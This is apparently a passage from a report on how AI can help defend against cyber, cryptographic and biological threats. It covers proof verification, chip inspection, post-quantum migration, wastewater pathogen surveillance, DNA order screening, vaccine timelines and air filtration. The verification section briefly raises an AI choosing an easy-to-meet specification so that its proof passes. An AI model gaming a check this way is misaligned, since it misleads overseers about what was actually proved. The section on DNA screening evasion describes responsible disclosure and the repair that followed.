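A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. If somebody forgot to require that r equal a or b, a function that always returned the largest number the computer could store would pass. That mistake is easy to see in a one-sentence specification, but the main specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, and someone has to judge whether it describes what users need.

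AI can write specifications too, but people then have to check them. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) found that the best model tested wrote a correct and complete specification only about half the time. Current models are probably better, but a proof checker can't detect whether a specification is missing something important. An AI could also choose a specification that is easy to meet so that its proof succeeds.

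A check can even pass without testing anything. One of the translators that Hassnain re-tested used a tool that compares two programs mathematically for a limited range of inputs. The tool passed 21 faulty translations, and in each case a setup mistake had kept it from reaching the comparison.

Klein and colleagues' proof also depends on the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code working correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but not the need to trust the processor itself. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way processors run instructions before it is known whether they are needed, and can extract secrets even from programs whose code has no errors.

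Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. None was in the part that the developers had proved correct. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about other software, mistakes in specifications and faults in the verification tools. Proved code therefore still needs testing, especially where it interacts with unproved code.

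Proving software correct does not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to rely more on such deception as memory errors become rarer.

### Making hardware easier to check

A buyer can compare software with its published source code, but can't easily see whether a chip matches its design. Someone in the supply chain could have added a hidden circuit that normal tests don't detect. Cutting the chip open might reveal the circuit, but would destroy the chip.

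*Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheaper method. Silicon lets some infrared light through, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits from the back while the chip is still on its circuit board. The owner can then compare the photograph with the design and look for blocks that are too large or don't belong.

The camera can't resolve individual transistors in a modern chip, so Huang combines the pictures with tests that the chip runs on itself. The tests check for small faults, while the pictures rule out the extra circuitry an attacker would need to fake the results. The method also requires a reference design that the owner trusts and packaging that leaves the back of the chip visible.

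Manufacturers have to make these choices before production because a patch can't add them to a finished chip. So IRIS is more practical for new security devices, such as those that store cryptographic keys, than for the billions of chips already in use.

### Replacing old cryptography

In cryptography, finding a weakness is often faster than replacing the systems that have it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI agents guided by experts had found two weaknesses in RSA, a widely used form of cryptography, when it uses old 1024-bit keys. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. The research took weeks. The US standards agency NIST told government agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013,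 so the owners of the systems now at risk have failed to replace them for more than a decade.

Longer RSA keys are still safe against ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could break them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that Claude, working largely on its own, improved on the best published quantum circuits, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and that this could bring practical quantum computers closer.

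In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by both quantum and conventional computers. Its draft timetable would end the use of RSA and similar methods by 2035. To switch, organisations have to find every place where they use the old methods, get compatible software from their suppliers, and often replace equipment that can't run it.

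A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when to start. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years it must stay secret, y is how long the replacement takes, and z is the time until a quantum computer can break the old method. A hospital might need to keep records secret for 15 years and take seven years to switch. Records that it sends just before the switch must stay secret until year 22. If the quantum computer arrives in year 12, an attacker who copied those records earlier can read them ten years too soon. Signatures are less urgent, because nobody can forge one until the computer exists, but devices that accept only old signatures on their updates may take longest to replace.

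AI can search code for old cryptographic methods, draft the changes and test whether two systems still work together. It can't make a supplier update a product or send an engineer to replace a meter. The new code needs as much care as the old. The 4,500 lines of OpenSSH code that strangers could reach implemented ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards.

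## Detecting new pathogens early

Health agencies usually learn about a new pathogen only after people have caught it. Biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring for outbreaks and new pathogens, can shorten that delay and leave more time to isolate the sick, hand out masks and develop a vaccine. AI can do much of the analysis, but it can't collect the samples, pay for the sequencing or make a government act on an alarm.

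### Where to take samples

A monitoring programme collects samples, extracts the genetic material, identifies the organisms it came from and reports anything worrying to a health agency. The kind of sample determines who is covered and how early an outbreak shows up.

Wastewater testing covers nearly everyone connected to a sewer, including people who feel well. In June 2026 the US national system had about 1,300 sites serving 144 million people, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026). Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, said that when a new coronavirus variant, BA.3.2, reached the country in late 2025, scientists found it in the sewage of about 20 states before anyone found it in a patient. But coverage was uneven, with 80 sites in California and fewer than five each in Louisiana and Mississippi.

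Testing travellers' wastewater can reveal a pathogen as it enters a country. In early tests, human viruses made up a much larger share of the genetic material in aircraft wastewater than in city sewage, according to a March update from SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. SecureBio also tested sewage from a site near an international airport and found a mumps vaccine strain that American doctors don't use. The strain probably came from someone vaccinated abroad shortly before flying in.

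Hospital samples contain more of the pathogen, and doctors can use the results to treat the patient. A sequencing project for severe respiratory illness at 18 British hospital sites took seven hours on average to reach a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests, according to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). But hospitals would be slow to notice a virus that, like HIV, spreads for months before it makes anyone seriously ill.

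SecureBio also pays field workers to collect nasal swabs in Boston, and had more than 16,000 by March. Air sampling is less developed. The British government plans to try it in busy places over the next year.

### Looking for one pathogen or for all of them

Most wastewater programmes use targeted tests, which look for a short stretch of genetic material from a pathogen chosen in advance. Britain's new wastewater system, for example, tests samples from 31 sites for 12 pathogens. These tests are cheap and sensitive, but they can't find a pathogen that isn't on the list.

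Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, in short fragments called reads. It can therefore pick up a virus that nobody has seen before. The difficulty is that almost all the reads come from bacteria and other harmless material, so a laboratory may have to pay for billions of reads to get a few from the new virus. The expected number is

pathogen reads = total reads × the pathogen's share of reads

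The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group now called SecureBio Detection, estimated these shares from real sewage in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues). It combined sequencing data from earlier American studies with estimates of how many local people had been infected at the time. In a week when 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, its share ranged from 3.8 in ten billion to 2.4 in ten million. A billion reads would therefore contain about 240 from the virus in the best case and probably none in the worst.

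Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected once 100 of its reads had accumulated over the outbreak. They then calculated what one site would have to spend each year to detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 before it had infected a given share of the population:

| Source of the sewage data | Reads needed each week to detect the virus by 1% infected | Yearly cost, by 1% infected | Yearly cost, by 0.01% infected |
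|---|---|---|---|
| Northern California | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Southern California | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Ohio | 260 billion | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

In a city of a million people, detecting the outbreak at 100 infections (0.01%) takes 100 times as many reads as detecting it at 10,000 (1%). In the Northern California case, the cost rises only 14-fold, because some costs are fixed for each sample and larger sequencing runs are cheaper per read.

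The differences between the rows probably come from differences in the sewers, such as how much rainwater they carry, and in how each laboratory prepared its samples. A new programme should therefore measure its own sensitivity with a virus that is already circulating before relying on it to detect an unknown one. Sensitivity also depends on the kind of virus. Norovirus, which infects the gut, would cost $52,200 to $141,000 a year to detect at 1%. Influenza didn't appear in the ordinary sequencing data, so a new virus that sheds as little into sewage could go unnoticed for longer than the table implies.

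Laboratories can cut the cost with probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses before sequencing. With a commercial set covering about 40 respiratory viruses, the yearly cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% fell from $1.98 million to $69,100 in the Northern California case and from $7.87 million to $287,000 in the Southern California case. But the probes may make it harder to detect a virus that isn't in the set, so a programme meant to catch engineered pathogens would still need to sequence some samples without them.

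### The systems running now

The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater data comes from CASPER, a network of American laboratories that includes SecureBio. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Each sample was sequenced to a depth of about a billion read pairs (a pair is one read from each end of a fragment). The results followed the same trends as targeted tests and clinical data for SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

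CASPER has also detected rarer infections. It identified a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people, and by March it had detected measles 21 times. These detections don't show how many cases it missed. SecureBio acknowledges that finding out would require checking how often CASPER failed to detect measles when it was present in a monitored area.

Speed is a bigger weakness. CASPER's record in March was seven days from taking a sample to notifying a health department, and in August SecureBio put its usual time at fourteen. Suppose infections double every four days and a worker takes a sample when 0.1% of a city has caught the virus. By the time a fourteen-day result arrives, about 1.1% will have caught it, compared with under 0.2% for a three-day result.

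The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut its turnaround time to three days within a year, according to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*. Most of the improvement should come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computers. SecureBio also plans to increase its output to 80 billion read pairs a week. An earlier plan, *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System*, estimated that the system would need about 75 billion a week to flag a virus that sheds like influenza before roughly 2% of the monitored population had caught it. Even the expanded system might therefore not flag such a virus until about 20,000 people in a city of a million had been infected.

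Public money is less certain. Congress paid for the US wastewater testing system with pandemic relief funds in 2021, and the system still didn't have its own budget line in June 2026. Scientific societies asked for at least $120 million for the year starting in October. Testing continued after that year began. *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, was still being updated on 9 October, and several states had said they had enough money to continue into 2027 or later. Federal support for sequencing pathogens has also shrunk, to about $155 million in the 2026 budget year, and the government requested $70 million for 2027, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026).

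The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed spending up to $100 million a year on a federal metagenomic system that would use AI to analyse billions of reads a day. At Grimm and colleagues' prices, $100 million a year would pay for about 50 sites able to catch a virus like SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% if they resembled the Northern California site, about 12 if they resembled the Southern California one, and none if they resembled the Ohio one. Sequencing has been getting cheaper, so a new system should do better. But these estimates vary so much that a government can't easily know how many such sites its money would pay for, and RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* gives this kind of uncertainty as one reason for the lack of investment.

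### What AI adds to the analysis

Software can pick out the few worrying reads by comparing each one with known pathogens, which also reveals their unfamiliar relatives. To find engineered organisms, CASPER uses chimera detection, which looks for reads that join genetic sequences not normally found together. A second program then reconstructs the genetic material on either side of the join so that a person can see which organism the read came from. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, the method has detected one engineered virus in real sewage, a harmless one from vaccine research near a monitored site. Detecting an engineered organism without such a join would require another method.

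Even a tiny error rate produces a lot of work at this scale. If software wrongly flagged one read pair in a billion, reviewers would get 80 false alarms a week from 80 billion read pairs. SecureBio now sends its flagged reads to general-purpose AI models, which have instructions for judging them and access to a database of known sequences. The models settle the clear cases, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%.

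That figure measures saved labour rather than accuracy, so SecureBio would also need to know how often the models dismiss a real threat. It could test this by hiding known engineered sequences in ordinary data and counting how many the AI misses. SecureBio plans to have its own staff and outside consultants attack the system to look for threats it would miss.

Other tests are at an early stage. The UK government and Canada's public health agency have completed a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering, but the British report gives no rates for misses or false alarms. *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance*, from the company LatchBio, describes a set of 100 problems the company has built for AI agents. The agents receive realistic sequencing data and have to choose the tools, reference sequences and thresholds themselves. Some problems involve anomalies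 or engineered sequences. A health agency could use tests like these to compare agents, then repeat the comparison on its own samples.

AI could also combine signals that are each too weak to justify an alarm, such as a strange genetic sequence in sewage and a few unexplained cases of pneumonia in the same city. Agencies would first have to share their data. Britain's Biothreats Radar, which 14 government bodies use, brings together government records and public reports about human, animal and plant diseases. Officials used it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, and the government plans to add automated detection.

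The cost of sequencing still limits what AI can do. SecureBio says its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been running well below that because of the cost of supplies. OpenAI offers developers of early-warning systems free use of a life-sciences model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, but the model can't find a virus in a sample that was too expensive to sequence.

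### Deciding whether an alarm is real

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American wastewater found fragments of SARS-CoV-2 together with what looked like synthetic material, and told health officials that it couldn't rule out something malicious. The report was full of jargon, didn't explain how the samples were collected, and arrived just before a holiday weekend. Experts needed several days to work out that the material was laboratory contamination. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes the case and attributes the delay to the lack of a standard procedure for assessing such a signal.

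A correct detection can mislead people too. In 2024 several wastewater sites reported H5 bird flu, and health departments began costly investigations. The virus had come from milk processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles, not from infected people.

The same result can call for different responses in different places. Finding anthrax in the wastewater of Uvalde, Texas, is unsurprising because the bacterium lives in the local environment. Detecting Nipah virus, a deadly infection found mainly in South and Southeast Asia, in Nashville would most likely be a laboratory error, so officials should repeat the test first. The Center recommends sorting signals into levels of concern and agreeing in advance who must be told at each level, who may act and how quickly. AI could draft the assessment, but an official would still have to accept the risk of being wrong.

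Too many false alarms can ruin a detection system. BioWatch, a US programme that monitors city air for biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials partly for this reason. The American network for tracing food poisoning, which introduced genetic sequencing together with common methods, shared data and trained staff, did better. The Center cites an estimate that it prevents 270,000 illnesses a year.

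### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus or toxin may have to order the DNA from a manufacturer, so checking orders can reveal an attack before anyone is infected. Screening software compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and staff examine the matches.

Screening DNA orders works less well if AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but it does the same job. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing for this weakness in 2023. They used AI to generate thousands of variants of the poison ricin and worked with two large DNA suppliers to check whether the suppliers' software would detect them. Up to 100% of the variants got through, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The full study covered 72 proteins and, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose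 Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), 76,080 sequences. The team ran all the tests on computers and made none of the proteins.

Horvitz's team handled the discovery like a software vulnerability. They told a small group of experts and screening companies, helped develop a repair, and published in *Science* only in October 2025, about two years after the work began. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the process. The *Science* paper reported that the repaired tools caught about 97%, on average, of the variants most likely to still work. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 100%, which was the worst result for variants of a single toxin. But the improvement was large, though the tools would still miss about 30 in every 1,000 such variants.

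It is unclear how many of the variants would have been harmful. In a related laboratory study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made redesigned versions of harmless proteins. They concluded that AI tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it stayed active and escaped screening. Design tools have improved since then, so screening companies will have to repeat the tests and the repairs.

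The patch works only at the companies that install it. Harvard's Belfer Center lists suppliers that don't screen at all as one weakness of the current barriers. People who own a machine for making DNA can also avoid screening, because they don't have to place an order. Manufacturers could vet buyers, but a machine can later pass to someone else, so it would be safer to build screening into the machine as well.

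Britain's screening rules are still only guidance. The government has surveyed how many companies follow them and expects to decide by mid-2027 whether to make them law. A legal requirement would cover companies that now save money by not screening, but it would not bind suppliers abroad unless other countries adopted similar rules.

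## Speeding up vaccines, treatments and physical protection

An early warning helps only if people can then protect themselves. For a new virus, that usually means waiting for a vaccine, which must be designed, tested in the laboratory and in people, approved, manufactured and delivered. AI has improved the design step the most, but that step was already the shortest.

### Two outbreaks, six years apart

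Scientists in China published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within three days. It could move this quickly because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, almost 11 months after the genome appeared.

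On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine existed. By 29 November the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

| Step | COVID-19, from the published genome | Bundibugyo, from the declared outbreak |
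|---|---|---|
| First volunteer receives a new vaccine | Day 66 | About day 80 |
| A new vaccine enters a trial of whether it prevents disease | Day 199 | Day 199 |
| First approval | Day 327 | None by early December |

The figure of 80 days comes from Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, who count from the first reported case. The comparison is rough, since COVID-19 vaccines attracted far more money. But slow design can't explain the delay in 2026. Scientists had known Bundibugyo virus since 2007, so they could have prepared a vaccine years earlier. They considered the disease rare and concentrated on the more common Ebola virus instead, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?*

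### The 100 Days Mission

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness* describes CEPI's 100 Days Mission to make new vaccines possible within 100 days of scientists recognising a pathogen as a pandemic threat. Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* that the 100 days start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. Any weeks lost to slow detection are added to the 100 days.

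Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that if COVID-19 vaccines had been available after 100 days, they would have prevented 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021.

CEPI's plan depends on doing most of the work before an outbreak. About 25 families of viruses infect people. For a typical member of each family, developers can identify a good target protein, choose a way to deliver it, and test the vaccine's safety and dose in volunteers. When a relative of that virus appears, they swap in the new virus's protein and keep the rest. CEPI calls the collection a vaccine library. Its *disease x* gives the example of a vaccine against a tick-borne virus from the phenuivirus family. In 2018, Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking at least one vaccine for each of 11 epidemic diseases through early human trials would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

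Preparation helped speed up the vaccine response to the Bundibugyo outbreak. CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and two vaccines were in human trials within 11 weeks. Oxford University and Moderna reused technology from their COVID-19 vaccines, a carrier virus and mRNA respectively, so they already knew a lot about the safety of their new candidates.

Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, entered the main trial even sooner. It was the first vaccine in the Tumaini efficacy trial, which began on 26 October, five weeks before Oxford's candidate joined (Epicentre, *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC*, 2026; CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). HZI's *Antikörper nach Ebola-Impfung neutralisieren aktuelle Bundibugyo-Virusvariante* reports that,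 in the laboratory, antibodies from people vaccinated against the common virus also neutralise the current Bundibugyo variant. This gives some reason for hope, but it is still unknown whether Ervebo prevents Bundibugyo disease.

### What AI has shortened at each stage

**Design.** An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved three of the 327 days it took to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. AI is more useful for designing vaccines in advance that also work against viruses nobody has seen yet. Researchers at Cambridge used AI to compare viruses from the family that includes SARS and COVID-19, and to design an antigen (the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise) from features that rarely change. Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* reports that the first human trial found the vaccine safe, but that the immune responses were modest and nobody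 knows how long they last. The trial was still slow, as volunteers began receiving the vaccine in December 2021 and the results came out in 2026.

CEPI has also supported AI-designed antigens for H5N1 bird flu. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* says that having these antigens ready would let scientists create a vaccine against a new strain within days.

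**Laboratory tests.** AI can reduce the number of poor vaccine candidates that reach the laboratory. Jonathan Heeney, who led the Cambridge work, said in Gavi's article *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don't yet exist?* that AI can search millions of possible antigens, while a person might compare hundreds of sequences. His team then makes the best 10 to 20, tests each one, and continues with three to six. Animals still need weeks to develop an immune response. In 2020, developers saved time by running some animal studies alongside the first human trials.

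**Trials.** The main trial is slow because people have to fall ill before anyone can tell whether the vaccine works. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. It reported 95% efficacy after 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. With 20,000 people on placebo, it takes less than a month to reach 160 cases if 1% of them catch the disease each month, but eight months if only 0.1% do.

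Tumaini shortens this wait by enrolling contacts of confirmed patients, who are at much higher risk of infection than the general population. Deliberately infecting volunteers would be even faster, but hardly anyone would consider it ethical with a virus that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections.

AI can help prepare clinical trials. Johnson & Johnson used a machine-learning forecast from MIT to choose COVID-19 trial sites where many people were likely to be infected. PATH's *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials* describes a project with CEPI to assess whether AI can speed up writing trial protocols. Writing the protocol faster can help a trial start sooner, but it doesn't make cases accumulate faster.

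**Approval.** In 2020 the US regulator, the FDA, authorised Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine 21 days after the company applied, so even an instant review would have saved only three weeks. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, but some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that didn't exist.

The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of Oxford's vaccine substance for the first trials. By the end of November it had made about 620,000 doses, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Lurie and Kelland credit earlier investment and established partnerships for this speed, and don't mention AI. Someone also has to risk paying for doses that may be useless, and in August CEPI still needed $128 million to keep its programme on schedule.

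Samsung Biologics has agreed to prepare a process that could supply up to 50 million vaccine doses, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy*. At two doses each, that would cover 25 million people, far fewer than would need vaccinating in a pandemic.

**Delivery.** By the end of 2021 the world had given about nine billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any. In the Congo, Lurie and Kelland judged that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective rollout. Better vaccine design might help a little. The Cambridge vaccine, for example, uses DNA, which is easier to store than mRNA, and a jet of liquid delivers it through the skin without a needle.

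### Drugs and antibodies prepared in advance

A drug that has already passed safety tests can go straight into an efficacy trial. In early February 2020, the company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing medicines that might work against COVID-19 and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in November, and the British RECOVERY trial later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients by 13%. The search took days, but testing and authorisation took another nine months, even though the drug was already on sale.

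Existing drugs had a similar head start in the Bundibugyo outbreak. WHO's *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial* (2026) reports that a trial of treatments for patients opened on 2 July, which was 48 days after the country declared the outbreak. Another trial began that month with obeldesivir, a pill that Gilead had already tested against COVID-19. The pill interferes with the enzyme that many viruses use to copy their genes. This enzyme varies less between viruses than the surface proteins that vaccines and antibodies usually target, so one drug may work against several virus families.

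The obeldesivir trial gives the pill to people within five days of contact with an Ebola patient, before they have symptoms. If it works, it could protect them during the days or weeks that a vaccine needs to take effect. ABC News' *Inside the study for a remedy to fight Congo's deadliest Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported that the trial had enrolled just over 250 of nearly 1,000 planned participants by early October. At that rate, filling the trial would take about a year. Recruitment is slow because it is hard to find exposed people and persuade them to travel to the centre, and a better drug wouldn't solve either problem.

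Medicines that AI helped to design are at an earlier stage. Insilico Medicine's coronavirus pill ISM3312 and Generate:Biomedicines' coronavirus antibody GB-0669 had both reached early human trials by 2023, but no large trial has shown that either one prevents or cures disease. The design methods are improving quickly. In June 2025 Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies its AI had designed from scratch attached to their targets, whereas earlier methods often needed thousands of attempts to find one that did.

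Red Queen Bio, a company backed by OpenAI, designs antibodies with AI, tests them in the laboratory and uses the results to improve the next designs. It has started with influenza, including bird flu, and plans its first clinical trials for 2027, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Nikolai Eroshenko, wants antibodies that bind tightly so that each person needs a smaller dose. Protecting ten million people would take three tonnes of antibody at 300 milligrams each, but 300 kilograms at 30 milligrams each.

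Antibodies start to protect people almost at once, but a virus can change so that they no longer recognise it. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the COVID-19 antibody combination Evusheld in January 2023 because most of the variants then circulating had escaped it. An attacker who knew which antibodies a government had stockpiled could try to design a virus that escapes them, so it would be safer to stockpile several drugs that work in different ways.

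Preparing broad-acting drugs in advance matters more than designing them quickly, because an outbreak grows while trials run. If cases double every week, 100 cases become about 1.6 million in 14 weeks, or 98 days. Yet research on these drugs is behind. A 2026 review of the 100 Days Mission called for a coalition to deal with persistent gaps in antiviral research, according to the University of Oxford.

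### Protection against any airborne pathogen

Respirators, air filters and ultraviolet light can protect people from the first day of an outbreak. The costs below are rough.

| Measure | What it does | Cost | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirator | A well-fitted one lets through about a tenth of the particles or less | $20–40 per person | Minutes from a local store, months if a factory has to make it |
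| Portable air filter | Removes particles from the whole room | $60–300 per unit | Under an hour |
| Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling | Kill microbes as air circulates past | $1,000–2,000 per room | About a day, with an electrician |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Kill microbes throughout the room, at a wavelength that barely penetrates skin | From about $500 per lamp | A few hours |

Respirators have to be in stock before a pandemic. In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic would require. Reusable respirators make stockpiling more practical because each can last for months with spare filters. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion.

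Even the best masks protect people only if they wear them. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages in which free masks and encouragement raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical or cloth, which leak more than respirators.

Cleaner air protects everyone in a room without any effort from them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus is roughly

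concentration = virus released per hour / clean air supplied per hour

If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of six more changes, the total rises from two to eight and the concentration of airborne pathogens falls to a quarter. In many classrooms, a box fan with furnace filters taped around it can provide those six changes for under $100, though it is noisy.

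The evidence from real buildings is less consistent. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms and found that mechanical ventilation was associated with at least a 74% lower risk of students catching COVID-19. Only 316 classrooms had it, and their schools may have differed in other ways. Falkenberg and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from portable filters in German kindergartens, where children play close together and may infect one another before a filter can clean the air.

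Ultraviolet light has a longer record. In a hospital in Lima, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward with tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals caught tuberculosis from untreated air, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. Far-ultraviolet lamps removed 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber (Eadie and colleagues, 2022), but no comparable results exist yet for infections in people. These lamps also produce a little ozone, so the room needs some ventilation.

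AI can work out how many filters or lamps each room needs, but factories still have to make them and people have to install and maintain them.

### Could stacked measures stop even measles?

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin estimates that several measures together could reduce it by perhaps 10 to 20 times for airborne diseases. He suggests a factor of 4 from cleaner air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they should quarantine, and 1.5 from strengthening the immune defences of the airways, which multiply to 18. Measles has a reproduction number of 12 to 18 where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would bring it down to between 0.7 and 1.

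Buterin concludes that no existing airborne disease could keep spreading, but his numbers leave no margin for measles. At the top of that range, each case would still lead to one more. With only the tenfold reduction at the low end of his estimate, the reproduction number would be 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would spread.

The factor for air has the best support. A 74% reduction is a factor of 3.8, close to Buterin's 4, though it applies only inside the treated classrooms. For testing to provide a factor of 3, quarantine would have to prevent two thirds of infections. People with measles become infectious about four days before the rash, so the test would have to detect them before they feel seriously ill. No test in wide use does this automatically. The immune factor is the most speculative. One candidate for a general immune boost, the tuberculosis vaccine BCG, failed to protect health workers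 from COVID-19 in a large international trial.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure removes the same share of the infections that the others leave. Suppose 60 of every 100 infections happen in public buildings and 40 at home, and only public buildings have cleaner air. The air measures reduce the 60 to 15, and quarantine reduces the 15 to 5. But people in quarantine are at home, so the 40 home infections remain. Stronger immunity then cuts the total from 45 to 30. The combined factor is about 3 instead of 18, and measles would have a reproduction number of 3.6 to 5.4. Filters at home and a separate room for the sick person would prevent some of the home infections.

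Something similar may have happened in American schools in the 1940s. Ultraviolet lamps appeared to protect pupils near Philadelphia from measles. Later trials elsewhere found much less benefit, probably because children also caught measles outside the classroom, for example on school buses.

### When only half of people take part

If a measure with factor f reaches a share a of possible infections, its real factor is

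1 / (1 − a × (1 − 1/f))

At 50% adoption, the factor for air falls from 4 to 1.6, for testing from 3 to 1.5, and for immunity from 1.5 to 1.2. Together they make 2.9. The result is worse if the same half adopts everything, because the other half has no protection at all. The table shows both cases, with the original strain of COVID-19 (a reproduction number of about 3) for comparison:

| Adoption | Combined factor | Measles | Original COVID-19 |
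|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.2 |
| 90% of each measure | 11 | 1.1–1.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% of each measure, spread independently | 2.9 | 4.2–6.3 | 1.04 |
| 50%, the same half for all three | 1.9 | 6.3–9.5 | 1.6 |

A drop in adoption from 100% to 90% is enough to let measles spread again. Buterin accepts that deploying many of his measures quickly may be unrealistic in today's world. He was responding to a scenario in which AI covers fields and forests with factories by 2030, and argued that the second-strongest AI in that world could surely install lamps and filters. Near-term AI can't help install them in this way.

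His earlier essay *d/acc* imagines a more achievable version, set in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air heavily, and an outbreak ends after about 60% of people put on masks when a sensor detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. Filtering the air first makes sense for a virus like the original COVID-19. If cleaner air really cut transmission by a factor of 4 everywhere, the reproduction number would fall from 3 to 0.75 before anybody changed their behaviour. A building's owner can also decide once to filter the air for everyone inside, while testing and masks depend on what each person does every day.

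Even the 50% case would leave much more time for a vaccine. If each round of infections takes five days, a virus with a reproduction number of 3 goes from 100 new cases per round to nearly six million within 50 days, unless it runs out of people to infect. With a reproduction number of 1.04, it would cause only about 500 new cases per round after 199 days, when a vaccine on the Bundibugyo schedule would enter its efficacy trial.

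## Helping governments decide, forecast and respond to crises

Masks, software patches and vaccines protect people only if somebody decides to use them in time. If cases of a new disease double every week, a government that spends three weeks debating whether to act will face eight times as many cases when it does. Institutions are therefore targets too, because an attacker who confuses officials with false reports, or floods them with bogus applications, may not have to defeat the other defences.

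Near-term AI could help officials anticipate events, do routine work and manage emergencies. The evidence is best for forecasting, because researchers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, while policy advice is much harder to check.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

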